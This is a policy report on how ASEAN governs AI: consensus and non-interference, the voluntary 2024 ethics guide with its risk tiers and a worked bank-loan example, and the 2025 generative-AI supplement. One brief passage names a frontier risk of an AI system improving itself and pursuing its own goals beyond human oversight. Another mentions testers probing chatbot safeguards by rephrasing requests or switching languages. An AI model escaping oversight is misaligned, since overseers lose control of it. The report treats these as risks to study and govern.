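# ASEAN's Approach to AI Governance and Its Planned AI Safety Network

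## ASEAN and how it makes policy

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is an intergovernmental organisation of eleven states with about 684 million people. It has no parliament that can pass laws and no regulator that could enforce a rule on artificial intelligence (AI). Its governments have dealt with AI mostly through voluntary documents. They endorsed a guide on AI governance and ethics in 2024 and a supplement in 2025 on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code. In October 2025 their leaders agreed to establish an ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI Safe. The governments prefer voluntary documents in large part because of how ASEAN makes decisions and how much its members differ.

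Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in Bangkok on 8 August 1967. According to ASEAN, Brunei joined in 1984, Vietnam in 1995, Laos and Myanmar in 1997, and Cambodia in 1999. Timor-Leste joined on 26 October 2025. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, ranks ASEAN as the world's fifth-largest economy, with a combined output of around $3.8 trillion in 2024 (*The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN)*, 2026).

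ASEAN's members differ greatly in population and economic output. Indonesia had 282 million people in 2024 and Brunei has fewer than half a million, according to International Monetary Fund figures in the *List of ASEAN countries by GDP*. The same list puts output per person in 2025 at about $2,870 in Cambodia, $2,100 in Laos and $1,490 in Timor-Leste. Seasia's *ASEAN GDP per capita ranking* gives the Fund's 2026 forecast for Singapore as $99,040, more than sixty times Timor-Leste's 2025 figure. Vietnam's Ministry of Industry and Trade estimates that Timor-Leste's whole economy was worth nearly $1.9 billion in 2024.

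Political systems vary just as much. *ASEAN Charter* (Angeles and Yusingco, 2017) listed an absolute monarchy in Brunei, republics in Indonesia, Singapore and the Philippines, and constitutional monarchies in Cambodia, Malaysia and Thailand. Some members are in effect one-party states, and Myanmar has been in a widening civil war since its army seized power in 2021. Officials from these countries work together in English, but most of their citizens mainly use other languages. Khmer, Lao and Burmese are low-resource languages, meaning that little digital text exists in them for building or testing AI systems. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) also found uneven preparation, with six of the eleven countries having published national AI strategies by mid-2025.

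### Consensus and non-interference

The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) gave ASEAN a legal constitution forty years after its founding. It formalized two practices that members already followed. Under Article 20, members decide by consultation and consensus. In practice, a proposal passes when no government blocks it, so Laos can stop one as easily as Indonesia can. If consensus fails, the leaders may choose another way to decide, but they are not obliged to vote. Article 2 commits members to non-interference in one another's internal affairs.

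ASEAN's principles of consensus and non-interference both favour soft law, which is guidance that governments expect states or firms to follow but that no court or regulator enforces. A binding rule needs every member's consent, so the government that wants it least can hold out for weaker wording. Checking compliance also means judging how a member runs its own ministries, police or hospitals, which is roughly what non-interference exists to prevent. A government that dislikes part of a voluntary guide can endorse the guide and ignore that part.

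Differences in members' capacity also shape ASEAN policy. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* attributes the 2024 guide's light touch partly to differences in digital readiness, systems of government and institutional capacity. The council represents companies that would bear the cost of binding rules, so its approval is unsurprising. Its point about capacity still holds, because Singapore could implement a rule that Timor-Leste has no office to administer.

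In early 2024, Martin Romualdez, Speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, announced that the Philippines would propose a binding regional framework on AI when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. *ASEAN Declaration on AI Policy* (2024), a note published the following month by the consultancy The Asia Group, said that binding commitments might be "a bridge too far" for most members. The Philippines' year as chair is almost over, and ASEAN still governs AI mainly through voluntary guidance.

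Article 21 of the ASEAN Charter lets some members go ahead with an economic commitment while others wait, a formula known as "ASEAN Minus X". All members must first agree to use the formula, and it covers only the implementation of economic commitments. Joint safety testing of AI systems may not qualify.

Critics say that the "ASEAN Way" keeps the group from acting strongly, while defenders credit it with decades of peace and growth. Among the defenders, Angeles and Yusingco regard consensus and non-interference as the reason the association has lasted. On AI, Chua and colleagues warn that differing national priorities could end in gridlock. These views are compatible, because governments stay in ASEAN knowing that the other members cannot outvote them, but the need for consensus also makes demanding agreements slow to reach. According to the Government of Timor-Leste's *ASEAN Media Guide*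 (2025), fourteen years passed between the country's formal application and its admission, a decision that leaders take by consensus. Some of that delay may have had other causes, since an applicant must also show that it can carry out the obligations of membership.

### What a guide, a declaration and a treaty oblige a state to do

The Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (ASEAN, 2024) offers advice to organisations and governments in the region. Ministers endorsed it, but a guide creates no legal duty. A government that ignores the advice breaks no law, and a firm that ignores it risks a penalty only where a national law requires the same thing.

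A leaders' declaration is a public promise by heads of state or government. Courts ordinarily cannot enforce it, but it carries weight inside ASEAN because Article 10 of the Charter requires ministers to implement the leaders' decisions in their own fields. Leaders can use a declaration to assign work to officials, create a body or open a negotiation, but not to change the domestic law of a member state such as Thailand. These promises can also go unfulfilled for many years. In 2002, ASEAN and China signed a nonbinding declaration on conduct in the South China Sea and undertook to work towards a formal code. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Philippines still named that code as a priority for its 2026 chairmanship.

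A treaty binds the states that ratify it, meaning those that formally confirm their signature through domestic procedures. These states may have to pass legislation to comply. The Charter is a treaty, and so is the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), which ministers signed on 14 November 2026. The ASEAN Secretariat expects it to enter into force in early 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026).

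Even with a treaty, enforcement can depend on a political decision. The Charter provides for mediation, arbitration and, for economic agreements, a separate disputes protocol. If a state loses a case and does not comply, Article 27 lets the injured member take the matter to ASEAN's leaders. The leaders must then decide by consensus, and the Charter does not exclude the state in breach from that decision.

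### From the leaders to the working group

The ASEAN Summit, the meeting of heads of state or government, is ASEAN's highest policy-making body and normally meets twice a year. The chair rotates annually. The Philippines held it in 2026 and has handed it to Singapore for 2027 (Xinhua, *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines*, 2026).

Below the leaders, three councils oversee the ministers for political and security affairs, for the economy, and for social and cultural affairs. Digital policy falls under the economic council. An annex to the 2007 Charter lists the telecommunications and information technology ministers under that council, and the ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN) succeeded their meeting. Ministers responsible for transnational crime report to the political and security council, and health ministers to the social and cultural one, so an AI problem that involves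 fraud or hospitals needs cooperation between bodies that answer to different councils.

ADGMIN has met once a year since 2021. The ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting (ADGSOM) prepares and carries out its decisions, and the ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI) reports to ADGSOM. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) chairs the working group. According to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, officials set the group up in Phnom Penh in March 2024, and in January 2025 ministers widened its task to leading and coordinating ASEAN's AI initiatives. The group's members draft regional frameworks, develop assessments for particular industries, commission joint studies and run workshops. They also deal with outside governments, including those of the United States and China, and with companies such as Microsoft and Google.

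The working group (WG-AI) had met five times by September 2025. That is a respectable pace for a committee of national officials, but testing AI systems, unlike drafting documents and running workshops, needs permanent technical staff. The job ministers gave WG-AI also seems to overlap with that of a separate Committee on Science, Technology and Innovation, which OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* describes as the body tasked with consolidating AI initiatives.

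The ASEAN Secretariat in Jakarta supports all these meetings. Unlike the European Commission, it cannot propose laws or fine companies. It also cannot make rules for member states or order a company to hand over an AI model for inspection. Its head, the Secretary-General, can monitor whether members carry out agreements, report on this to the leaders each year, offer mediation and speak for ASEAN within an approved mandate. Its staff can interpret the Charter when a member asks. Member governments fund the Secretariat's operating budget in equal shares, so Timor-Leste owes as much as Singapore, and the foreign ministers must approve the total.

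### Ethics guidance, safety work and evaluation

Suppose a hospital in Vientiane buys a medical chatbot from an American company. AI ethics guidance would advise the hospital to name someone responsible for the system, tell patients they are talking to a machine, watch for unfair treatment of some groups, and leave serious decisions to a doctor. AI safety work would involve testing how the chatbot responds when a patient describes the signs of a stroke in Lao, and trying to fix any problems.

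The main way to find out is an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it fails and whether its safeguards hold. For the chatbot, testers might write several hundred questions, including some it should refuse or refer to a doctor, and decide in advance what counts as a failure. They would ask each question more than once, because the same words can produce different answers, and record how often the system fails. They would then try to defeat the safeguards by rephrasing a forbidden request or switching languages midway.

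An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that evaluates AI systems, sometimes before release if the developer grants access, and researches their risks. Britain set up the first in 2023. Such an institute is usually separate from the regulator, and other authorities decide what to do about its results.

The terms in this field have no settled definitions. Chua and colleagues define AI safety as the prevention of unintended harm from the design, control and use of AI systems, and AI security more narrowly as the protection of those systems from attack. They count voluntary ethics guidelines as a form of "AI safety governance", so by their definition ASEAN was already making safety policy in 2024. This usage is defensible, but it can obscure the practical difference between advising an organisation to check a system and having people who are able to check it. They also separate societal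 risks, such as job losses and misinformation, from catastrophic risks, which are unlikely but could include an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Ethics guidance deals mostly with societal risks, while evaluations can be relevant to both kinds.

Southeast Asia mostly uses AI built by companies elsewhere. For some dangers, there is a strong argument for leaving the testing to those companies and their home governments, because the region has few specialists and repeating another institute's work would waste their time. If a model can help someone make a weapon, for example, a competent test in London is also informative for Jakarta. The argument is much weaker for harms that depend on language and local use. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Khmer, and a foreign developer with few Khmer-speaking customers has little commercial reason to check.

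The region's exposure is also growing. Internet use roughly doubled in a decade to more than 73 percent of the population in 2024, according to figures that Chua and colleagues cite, and forecasts put the digital economy at almost $1 trillion by 2030. The Philippines depends heavily on outsourced office work that AI could displace, and in Myanmar and Timor-Leste discussion has centred on immediate problems such as deepfakes and cybercrime. Ethics guidance is useful because hospitals, banks and ministries in the region decide how to deploy AI systems even when they had no part in building them. Without safety work, though, they have to rely on what developers tell them about how the systems behave.

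### The Digital Masterplan 2025 and the Singapore Declaration

ASEAN's formal work on AI guidance began with one action in its Digital Masterplan 2025 (ASEAN, 2021), which set out 37 actions under eight desired outcomes for 2021 to 2025. Action 2.7 called for a regional policy to "deliver best practice guidance on AI governance and ethics", together with guidance on radio spectrum for the internet of things, the network of connected sensors and machines. The masterplan listed this action under better broadband infrastructure and rated it of medium importance. It had no deadline because the timetable covered only high-importance actions.

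Most of the explanation of action 2.7 concerns an airport choosing between competing wireless technologies, and two sentences deal with AI. The planners reasoned that a digital economy needs consumers who are confident about using AI, and suggested that a regional guide on governance and ethics "could be developed" to promote understanding and trust. They gave AI guidance a commercial purpose, and action 2.7 doesn't mention testing systems or recording failures. Twentytwo13's *Asean Digital Ministers' Meeting welcomes adoption of Asean Digital Masterplan 2030* reports that a successor masterplan now covers 2026 to 2030.

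Three years later, the digital ministers endorsed the guide at their fourth meeting, in Singapore, and on 2 February 2024 adopted ASEAN's *2024 Singapore Declaration* (2024), a seven-point statement on digital policy that also covers submarine cables and online scams. Its first point lists many regional frameworks that the ministers wanted to see adopted, starting with the AI guide; most of the others are about data. In the second, they agreed to work more closely on emerging technologies such as generative AI, and to establish WG-AI "to provide guidance on implementing AI governance frameworks". The Asia Group expected implementation to be sporadic and to vary by country. The ministers had set no deadline for members to put the guide into practice and did not ask them to report whether they had.

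## The 2024 Guide on AI Governance and Ethics

The guide that ministers endorsed in February 2024 (the 2024 Guide) is more than eighty pages long and contains seven principles, a four-part method for organisations, a questionnaire, six case studies and two chapters of advice for governments. Most of it is for developers, which design or produce AI systems, and deployers, which use them. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model is a deployer, and a bank that builds and uses its own is both. Deployers get more of the advice than developers, which makes sense in a region that buys much of its AI from abroad.

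The Guide covers "traditional AI", but its list of definitions does not include the term. ASEAN (2025) later explained it, in the supplement on generative AI, as AI that does tasks such as classifying data or giving recommendations. The Guide is also limited to "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". This wording leaves unclear whether the Guide covers dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

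Adoption of the Guide is voluntary, and existing and future national laws take precedence over it. ASEAN encourages governments to consult the Guide when they write their own policies, and calls it a "living document" that officials should review periodically with industry.

### The seven principles

| Principle | What developers and deployers should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when AI plays a part in a decision, what data it uses and for what purpose. Explain in simple terms how it reaches its results. |
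| Fairness and equity | Train the system on data that represent the population. Test it regularly for bias against particular groups and correct what the tests find. |
| Security and safety | Assess risks before release. Make sure that people can step in or that the system can shut itself down safely. Protect it against attacks, such as tampering with its training data. |
| Human-centricity | Design for people's benefit. Avoid "dark patterns", which are designs that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make. Consider the effect on jobs. |
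| Privacy and data governance | Obtain consent or have another legal basis for using personal data. Collect only what the system needs and control who can see it. |
| Accountability and integrity | Give named roles responsibility for the system's decisions. Record errors and correct them. |
| Robustness and reliability | Test the system rigorously before release, including with faulty or unexpected inputs, and check that its results are consistent. |

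Some of these principles conflict, and the guide resolves a few of the conflicts. A bank may keep the workings of its fraud-detection system secret, because criminals could use an explanation to evade it. If a model is too complex to explain, the deployer can instead describe the effects of its decisions or document that it gives the same result for the same case. Showing that results are consistent is a much weaker standard than explaining them, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

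The Guide's principles on fairness and privacy are hard to reconcile. The Guide says developers should avoid basing decisions on ethnicity or gender, but encourages them to use these characteristics to check results for bias. A lender cannot compare refusal rates between ethnic groups unless it knows its applicants' ethnicity, yet the privacy principle discourages it from collecting data it doesn't need. The Guide leaves each organisation to decide whether it needs such data to test for bias.

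### Governance, operations and communication

The guide's method for putting its principles into practice has four components. One is internal governance, which sets out who inside an organisation is responsible for its AI. A company can set up an ethics board with members from law, technology, ethics and other fields, or give the work to a committee that already manages risk. The company should define people's duties, train them and pass riskier cases up to more senior staff. The guide includes an example with three levels of escalation from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. ASEAN accepts that a dedicated board may be too much of a burden for a small company and suggests that such a company concentrate on managing the risks.

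The operations component covers five stages in a system's life, starting with defining the problem and checking that AI would improve matters. At the data stage, developers look for six kinds of bias. Representation bias, for example, arises when the training data poorly reflect the people the system will serve. Proxy bias can arise when a developer removes ethnicity from the data but leaves in something closely correlated with it, such as a postcode. At the modelling stage, developers try to make the system explainable and test how it handles faulty inputs. Business staff then check that it does its intended job, and the deployer tests it for unfair results.

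Monitoring continues after release, partly because of data drift, in which the cases a system handles gradually stop resembling its training data. Systems that retrain on their own outputs need particular care. If a model wrongly rejects loan applications from market traders and those rejections become new training data, each round of retraining can make the error worse.

The operations chapter lists many tests but few criteria for passing them. For instance, ASEAN advises developers to use "enough data" in the relevant languages but does not specify an amount. A company selling a Khmer-language system could follow this advice and still test very little in Khmer.

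Communication with stakeholders covers customers, employees and suppliers. Deployers should disclose their use of AI and provide a way to give feedback. The guide calls it "reasonable" to let people ask for a human review of a fully automated decision that could seriously affect them. Deployers should also consider letting people opt out, depending on how serious and reversible the harm is, whether there is another way to decide, and the cost of running two systems side by side.

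The advice on suppliers may be the most practical part of the Guide for firms in poorer member states. A deployer that buys its AI can require the developer by contract to disclose what data it used, how it built the model and what safeguards it added. The buyer can enforce such a term even though the Guide is voluntary. However, a rural lender in Cambodia may struggle to get a large foreign supplier to agree to it, and the information may not be available for off-the-shelf products. In that case, ASEAN advises the buyer to judge how much the missing information matters before going ahead.

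### Severity, probability and human control

The remaining component helps an organisation decide how closely people should supervise an AI system. The organisation rates the system as low or high on two axes, the severity and the probability of the harm it could cause, which gives four quadrants. What counts as harm depends on the industry, so a hospital should treat an error as severe more readily than an online shop would. ASEAN also asks how many people the system could affect, though this number has no separate axis.

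The Guide then describes three degrees of human involvement:

- With a **human in the loop**, the system only recommends and a person decides. A doctor who consults a diagnostic tool works this way.
- With a **human over the loop**, the system acts while a person watches and can take over, like the driver of a partly automated car who keeps both hands on the wheel.
- With a **human out of the loop**, the system acts alone and nobody can override it. ASEAN's example is an algorithm that recommends products to shoppers.

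The guide uses three risk tiers to connect the axes to these arrangements. Minimal-risk systems can run with little human intervention. Medium-risk systems need full or supervisory human control, depending on the system and the industry. High-risk systems need careful evaluation and tight human control so that they cannot make dangerous decisions on their own.

The tier definitions don't fit the four quadrants. A system is minimal-risk if severity and probability are both low, and high-risk if severity "and/or" probability is high. The table applies these definitions to invented cases.

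| Severity | Probability | Invented case | Tier as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A music app occasionally repeats a song | Minimal |
| Low | High | A shop's website often recommends things nobody wants | High |
| High | Low | A diagnostic tool very rarely misses a tumour | High |
| High | High | A loan model often refuses people who could repay | High |

No quadrant is left for medium risk. The shop's website also falls in the high-risk tier, where it would need tight human control, although ASEAN uses product recommendation as its example of a system that can run without human control. ASEAN presumably did not intend this, unless it considered a useless recommendation too trivial to count as harm.

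An organisation could make sense of the medium tier in two ways. It could treat the axes as continuous scales and put middling cases in the medium tier, although the Guide's own diagram offers only low and high. Or it could read "and/or" as "and", so that the two mixed quadrants become medium. The Guide later recommends a human in the loop for systems with high severity *and* probability, which supports the second reading. But that reading still puts the diagnostic tool and the shop's website in the same tier, though they clearly need different treatment. To separate them, an organisation has to use the additional factors that ASEAN lists, such as whether the harm is physical and whether anyone can reverse it. Two careful companies could weigh these factors differently and put the same product in different tiers.

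The European Union's AI Act takes much of this choice away from companies. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes legal duties on high-risk uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. Some other systems, such as chatbots, must disclose that they are AI, and most of the rest face few obligations. Reuters' *Exclusive-Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (2023) noted that a confidential draft of ASEAN's guide had no category of banned uses, and the final text has none either. It contains a general statement that nobody should use AI maliciously or to deceive people into decisions that harm them. Its tiers do not rule out software that scores citizens' behaviour, and only recommend keeping it under close human control.

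ASEAN members would have struggled to agree by consensus on a list of banned AI uses because, as Reuters pointed out, their rules on censorship, misinformation and hate speech differ widely. But without a list, officials in a country with no AI law of its own cannot point to any specific use that the region has jointly rejected.

### The questionnaire in Annex A

Annex A is a risk assessment template with 39 questions. Four concern the purpose of the system, and the rest follow the four components. Operations has 23 questions, most of them about data. Each question has a column of practices to consider and an empty box for the response. Some questions need a yes or no, while others, such as the one about the probability and severity of harm, need an explanation. For three questions, including whether the data are up to date, the practices column contains only "N.A.".

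The template has no scores or pass mark. ASEAN recommends keeping completed assessments for audits and answering complaints, but does not ask organisations to publish them or send them to a regulator. An organisation could therefore answer "no" throughout and deploy the system anyway. The template is more useful as a record. If a customer later complains, an organisation that answered honestly can show what it knew and why it went ahead.

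### A worked example: approving loans

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 personal loan applications each working day and wants to use a model to help decide on them. The model recommends approving or refusing each one, and five loan officers handle 200 applications each. These figures are invented.

The bank begins by stating its purpose: to answer applicants within a day instead of a week. Following Annex A, it compares the expected benefits with the costs and checks that the project fits its stated values. It makes the head of lending responsible for the rules the model should follow and a technical manager responsible for data, security and errors. A committee that includes the bank's risk and data protection officers must approve the release.

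The bank then estimates the harm. It rates severity as high because a wrongful refusal could leave someone without a home repair or a business, and a wrongful approval could give a family debts it cannot repay. Probability is harder to estimate because loan records show which borrowers defaulted, but not whether the people the bank refused would have repaid. The bank therefore asks senior staff to decide a sample of applications without seeing the model's recommendations. They conclude that 2% of the recommendations are wrong.

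Whether 2% is low or high depends on whether the bank measures probability per decision or over a period. Each applicant has a one in fifty chance of a wrong recommendation, but with 1,000 applications a day, the bank should expect about twenty wrong recommendations daily. The Guide sets no threshold and does not specify which measure to use. The choice does not affect the result here, because high severity alone puts the model in the high tier. The bank chooses to have a human in the loop, with an officer making every final decision.

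Next, the bank checks its data and finds that few of its past borrowers lived in rural areas. Of the day's 1,000 applicants, 800 live in towns and 200 in the countryside. The model makes ten wrong recommendations in each group, so its error rate is 1.25% for town applicants and 5% for rural ones. The overall rate of 2% hid this fourfold difference. ASEAN advises the bank to correct such an imbalance but does not specify how small the gap must be before the bank launches the model. The bank could gather more rural data, delay the launch or have its officers decide rural applications without the model.

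Finally, the bank tells applicants that it uses AI and lets them ask for a review. Its refusal letters could follow an example in the Guide, in which the applicant learns that they would have been approved if their average debt had been 15% lower. Once the model is in use, the bank repeats the rural and urban comparison every few months in case the applicants or the economy change.

#### Rubber-stamping

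Having a human in the loop protects applicants only if the officers notice the model's errors. ASEAN warns about automation bias, also called "rubber stamping risk", in which a reviewer gets so used to approving accurate outputs that they miss the occasional mistake.

In the bank's case, an officer who reviews 200 recommendations a day, 2% of them wrong, must find four errors among 196 correct recommendations. Even working eight hours without breaks, the officer has only 2.4 minutes per application. An officer who agrees with everything will still be right 98% of the time, so a manager who looks only at accuracy may not notice that the officer has stopped reading. If each of the five officers catches half the errors, ten wrong decisions a day get through, or 2,500 in a year of 250 working days.

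ASEAN's main advice is that reviewers should take the time and effort to assess each output. That is sensible, but the bank introduced the model to save time. Annex A has a more useful suggestion for safety-critical systems that a bank could borrow, which is to have the model send low-confidence cases to a person. Suppose it flags 30 of an officer's 200 applications, and these include three of the four errors. If the officer spends all the review time on the flagged cases, each one gets 16 minutes instead of 2.4. The fourth error still goes through without a proper check, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The Guide doesn't propose it, but the bank could also test whether the human check works by adding some applications with deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many each officer catches.

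### Advice to governments

The Guide recommends that national governments train workers, support AI companies, fund research, promote tools that help businesses apply the Guide, and teach the public about AI. More specifically, it suggests opening up selected government data, making it easier to transfer data across borders, and setting up "sandboxes" where researchers can try out products under supervision. It also suggests an online marketplace that could show investors how start-ups follow AI governance principles. One of the recommended tools is AI Verify, Singapore's software for testing AI systems.

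Most of the five recommendations are industrial policy. They do not include a new law, a regulator or a system for collecting reports of AI incidents, which are cases where the use or failure of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. A government could adopt all five and still have no way of knowing how often AI systems go wrong.

At the regional level, ASEAN recommended setting up the working group that became WG-AI, adapting the Guide to generative AI, and compiling examples of organisations that put the Guide into practice. The Guide identified six risks of generative AI, including convincing errors, deepfakes and leaks of private data, and suggested that developing guidance on them would be a good first project for the working group.

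### Six use cases

The six case studies cover Aboitiz Group, a Philippine conglomerate; EY, a global accounting and consulting firm; Gojek, an Indonesian ride-hailing and payments company; UCARE.AI, a Singaporean health technology start-up; and two parts of Singapore's government, the Smart Nation Group and the Ministry of Education. Half of the cases are Singaporean, including both from the public sector. None of the organisations is based in Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Thailand or Vietnam.

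Some of the Guide's cases describe practices in enough detail for another organisation to copy. UCARE.AI built a system that predicts hospital bills, with a stated accuracy of 82%, for four hospitals in Singapore. Two of its data scientists separately develop models for the same problem, managers compare the results, and medical advisers check the outputs before the client tests them. Gojek runs each new version of a model on a fixed set of data and releases it only if the results vary within a set limit. The Smart Nation Group lets government teams experiment freely with products based on large language models but requires approval before outside users test them and again before full release. Large language models are a form of generative AI, so this case falls outside the Guide's scope.

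The cases are all favourable and offer no independent evidence that the good practice they describe worked. EY, the subject of one case, sells advice on trustworthy AI. The UCARE.AI case contrasts "objective and consistent machine predictions" with human bias, although the Guide's chapter on data explains how machines pick up bias from the people and records they learn from. A case in which the checks failed would have taught readers more, but few companies would volunteer one for a document that also advertises them as responsible users of AI.

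### Singapore's model and the 2023 negotiations

The method comes largely from Singapore, whose Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) published the second edition of its Model AI Governance Framework in 2020. That framework has the same four components as the ASEAN guide, in almost the same words, the same matrix of severity and probability, and the same three degrees of human involvement. Some examples are also the same, such as the warning that many investors following one stock-picking algorithm could destabilise a market. ASEAN acknowledges that it adapted Annex A from a Singaporean self-assessment guide.

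Borrowing from Singapore's framework gave the region a method that companies had already used. Computer Weekly reported that the Singaporean bank DBS considered the framework's matrix when it introduced a model to detect money laundering, and chose a human-over-the-loop arrangement. The disadvantage is that the framework drew on companies such as Mastercard, whose AI council includes its chief data, privacy and information security officers, while many firms in the region have no such officers.

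IMDA, the Singaporean agency that chairs WG-AI, led the drafting of the Guide. The project ran from August 2022 to February 2024, according to IMDA's account in ITU's *The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, an entry for a United Nations technology prize. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the project began, which may explain why the Guide is about traditional AI. ASEAN ministers agreed in February 2023 that the region needed a guide, according to Reuters' *South-East Asia to set 'guardrails' on AI with new governance code* (2023).

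European officials were meanwhile promoting stricter rules in talks with at least ten Asian governments, including those of Singapore and the Philippines, according to Reuters' *EU’s AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries*. Alexandra van Huffelen, then the Dutch digital minister, hoped European regulation would be "copied, applicable and mirrored" elsewhere, as had happened with data protection. Officials from Singapore and the Philippines worried that hasty regulation would stifle innovation. In October 2023, a European Commission spokesperson told Reuters that the EU wanted similar principles and was not seeking full harmonisation.

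The EU did get principles fairly similar to its own. IMDA lists the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI among the Guide's models, along with work by UNESCO, the OECD, the United States, Japan and China. LSE's *Southeast Asia Artificial Intelligence Governance Guide in Formation* (2024) concludes that ASEAN did not side with any global power, which seems fair as a description of the principles. On enforcement, though, ASEAN was much closer to the voluntary American approach of the time. An IBM executive told Reuters that the company was pleased with how closely the draft matched a US risk management framework.

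Companies including IBM, Meta and Google received the draft for comment. IMDA's list of key contributors also includes Salesforce, the software trade association BSA, and American and European business councils. One of these, the US-ASEAN Business Council, later praised the Guide's light touch. The list includes no trade unions, consumer associations or human rights groups. Outsiders cannot tell how much the companies changed the draft, because it was confidential. However, the version that Reuters saw while companies were still commenting was already voluntary and banned no uses, so their comments alone cannot explain those features.

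### Reception and the case for a voluntary guide

*From Paper to Practice*, by Kristina Fong (2024), is the most detailed early assessment of the Guide. Fong, an economist at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, supports the voluntary approach and argues that anything more ambitious "would miss the mark" because members are so uneven in capacity. The Guide gives them a common starting point. When Fong wrote, Brunei and Laos had no AI governance policy and had not signalled one in related plans, while Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had specific policies of different kinds. Fong also approves of the Guide's emphasis on human control.

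Fong's main worry is cost. Following the Guide requires technical, legal and risk staff, and compliance costs more per employee in small firms than in large ones. Large companies could use good AI governance as a selling point while small competitors fall behind. Specialists are also scarce. Fong cites an industry estimate that the Asia-Pacific region was short of 2.7 million cybersecurity professionals in 2023, about two-thirds of the global gap. Fong proposes tax breaks or grants for small firms and a phased introduction starting with the most harmful uses. The Guide's tiers don't provide such a sequence, because they set how closely people should supervise a system, not which other safeguards a firm should adopt first.

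Business readiness may not match government readiness. Singapore's government scored highest in Southeast Asia on a 2023 index of AI readiness. But in a Cisco survey of large companies, 48% of Singaporean respondents considered their organisations fully or moderately prepared, compared with 71% in Indonesia. Fong treats this as some evidence of a disconnect, but notes that the survey measures managers' perceptions. The lower figure may also mean that Singaporean managers knew more about what their organisations lacked.

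The Guide is mostly about preventing harm, but Fong argues that victims of AI-enabled fraud or copying also need legal remedies. Updating existing laws on copyright and electronic commerce would be quicker than drafting new ones, but some member states lack the basic laws or the courts to apply them. Although Fong generally supports a light touch, he would also use formal legislation against crimes committed with AI.

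Ngo Di Lan, writing in the online commentary magazine Fulcrum, similarly called the Guide a crucial first step that may not be enough on its own. LawTech.Asia argues that governments can base their domestic frameworks on it instead of copying the EU, China or the United States. The Guide suits that purpose because it gives ministries with few specialists definitions, a method and a questionnaire that they would otherwise have to write. Regulators in different countries who start from the same text should also find it easier to accept one another's paperwork.

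The main argument against relying on a voluntary guide is that the organisation paying for the safeguards is often not the one that suffers without them. UCARE.AI has good reason to check its predictions, because patients and hospitals notice when a bill is wrong. The bank in the loan example has much less reason to fix its rural error rate, because refused applicants cannot see how it treated others and many will assume that the decision was correct. A careless bank could therefore ignore the Guide. This makes a voluntary guide easier to defend for uses where customers can see mistakes and go elsewhere than for lending, hiring or public benefits.

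It is difficult to establish how many firms follow the Guide, because it has no provision for them to register or report. Fong's assessment, published four months after the endorsement, gives no figures. The six use cases are not evidence of uptake, since ASEAN collected them before the Guide came out. UCARE.AI's use case describes aligning its practices with Singapore's framework, which DBS was also applying.

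## The 2025 guide on generative AI and the Responsible AI Roadmap

The 2024 Guide identified risks of generative AI and suggested some responses, but its detailed method was for traditional AI. Millions of people were already using chatbots and image generators when ministers endorsed the guide. At their next annual meeting, in Bangkok in January 2025, the ministers welcomed a supplement, the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* (the Expanded Guide). In ASEAN's *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025), they assigned WG-AI to recommend how members could work together on the areas the Expanded Guide outlines.

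The 2024 method suits systems with a narrow task. A bank can list what its loan model might get wrong, because the model only recommends approving or refusing an application. A chatbot can produce almost any text and may give different answers to the same question. ASEAN therefore advises developers to define an acceptable range of results and measure whether the system stays within it.

Responsibility is also harder to trace. The Vientiane hospital with the medical chatbot may depend on one company for the application, another for the servers and a third for the foundation model, a large model that can support many products. The hospital controls none of these, and a change to any of them could alter the advice its patients get.

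The Expanded Guide supplements the 2024 Guide, whose seven principles still apply. It is for policymakers, while the 2024 Guide was mostly for companies.

### Present risks and frontier risks

The Expanded Guide starts from the six risks that the 2024 Guide identified:

- Systems make fluent mistakes, such as wrong medical advice or insecure software code. ASEAN groups these with anthropomorphism, the tendency to treat a machine as a person.
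- They can amplify false or misleading information.
- People can use them for deepfakes, impersonation and fraud.
- They can infringe intellectual property, either through the works developers train them on or through output that too closely resembles an existing work.
- They can leak private data, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and employees type confidential material into them.
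- They can repeat the biases in their training data.

ASEAN describes the mistakes but barely discusses anthropomorphism, so officials get little help with, for example, users who become attached to a chatbot.

The supplement's main addition is a page on frontier and systemic risks. Frontier risks concern the misuse, control and alignment of highly advanced systems, where alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals people intend. ASEAN's examples include a system that helps someone build a biological weapon and one that improves itself and pursues its own goals without human oversight. Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI and include job losses and rising demand for energy and water.

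Large-scale scams and deepfake pornography are oddly classed as frontier risks, although fraud and deepfakes are also listed as present ones. ASEAN reported a broad consensus that the technology of the time could not escape human control, and it treated autonomous systems as a longer-term concern. That view has quickly become dated, because companies now sell AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

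### Accountability, data and disclosure

The Expanded Guide recommends fourteen actions in nine areas, all for ASEAN as a region. ASEAN excluded advice to national policymakers from the exercise, but the guide's conclusion recommends that member states apply it voluntarily. In practice, a government's role is mostly to send officials to regional discussions, contribute data and examples, and help agree on common texts.

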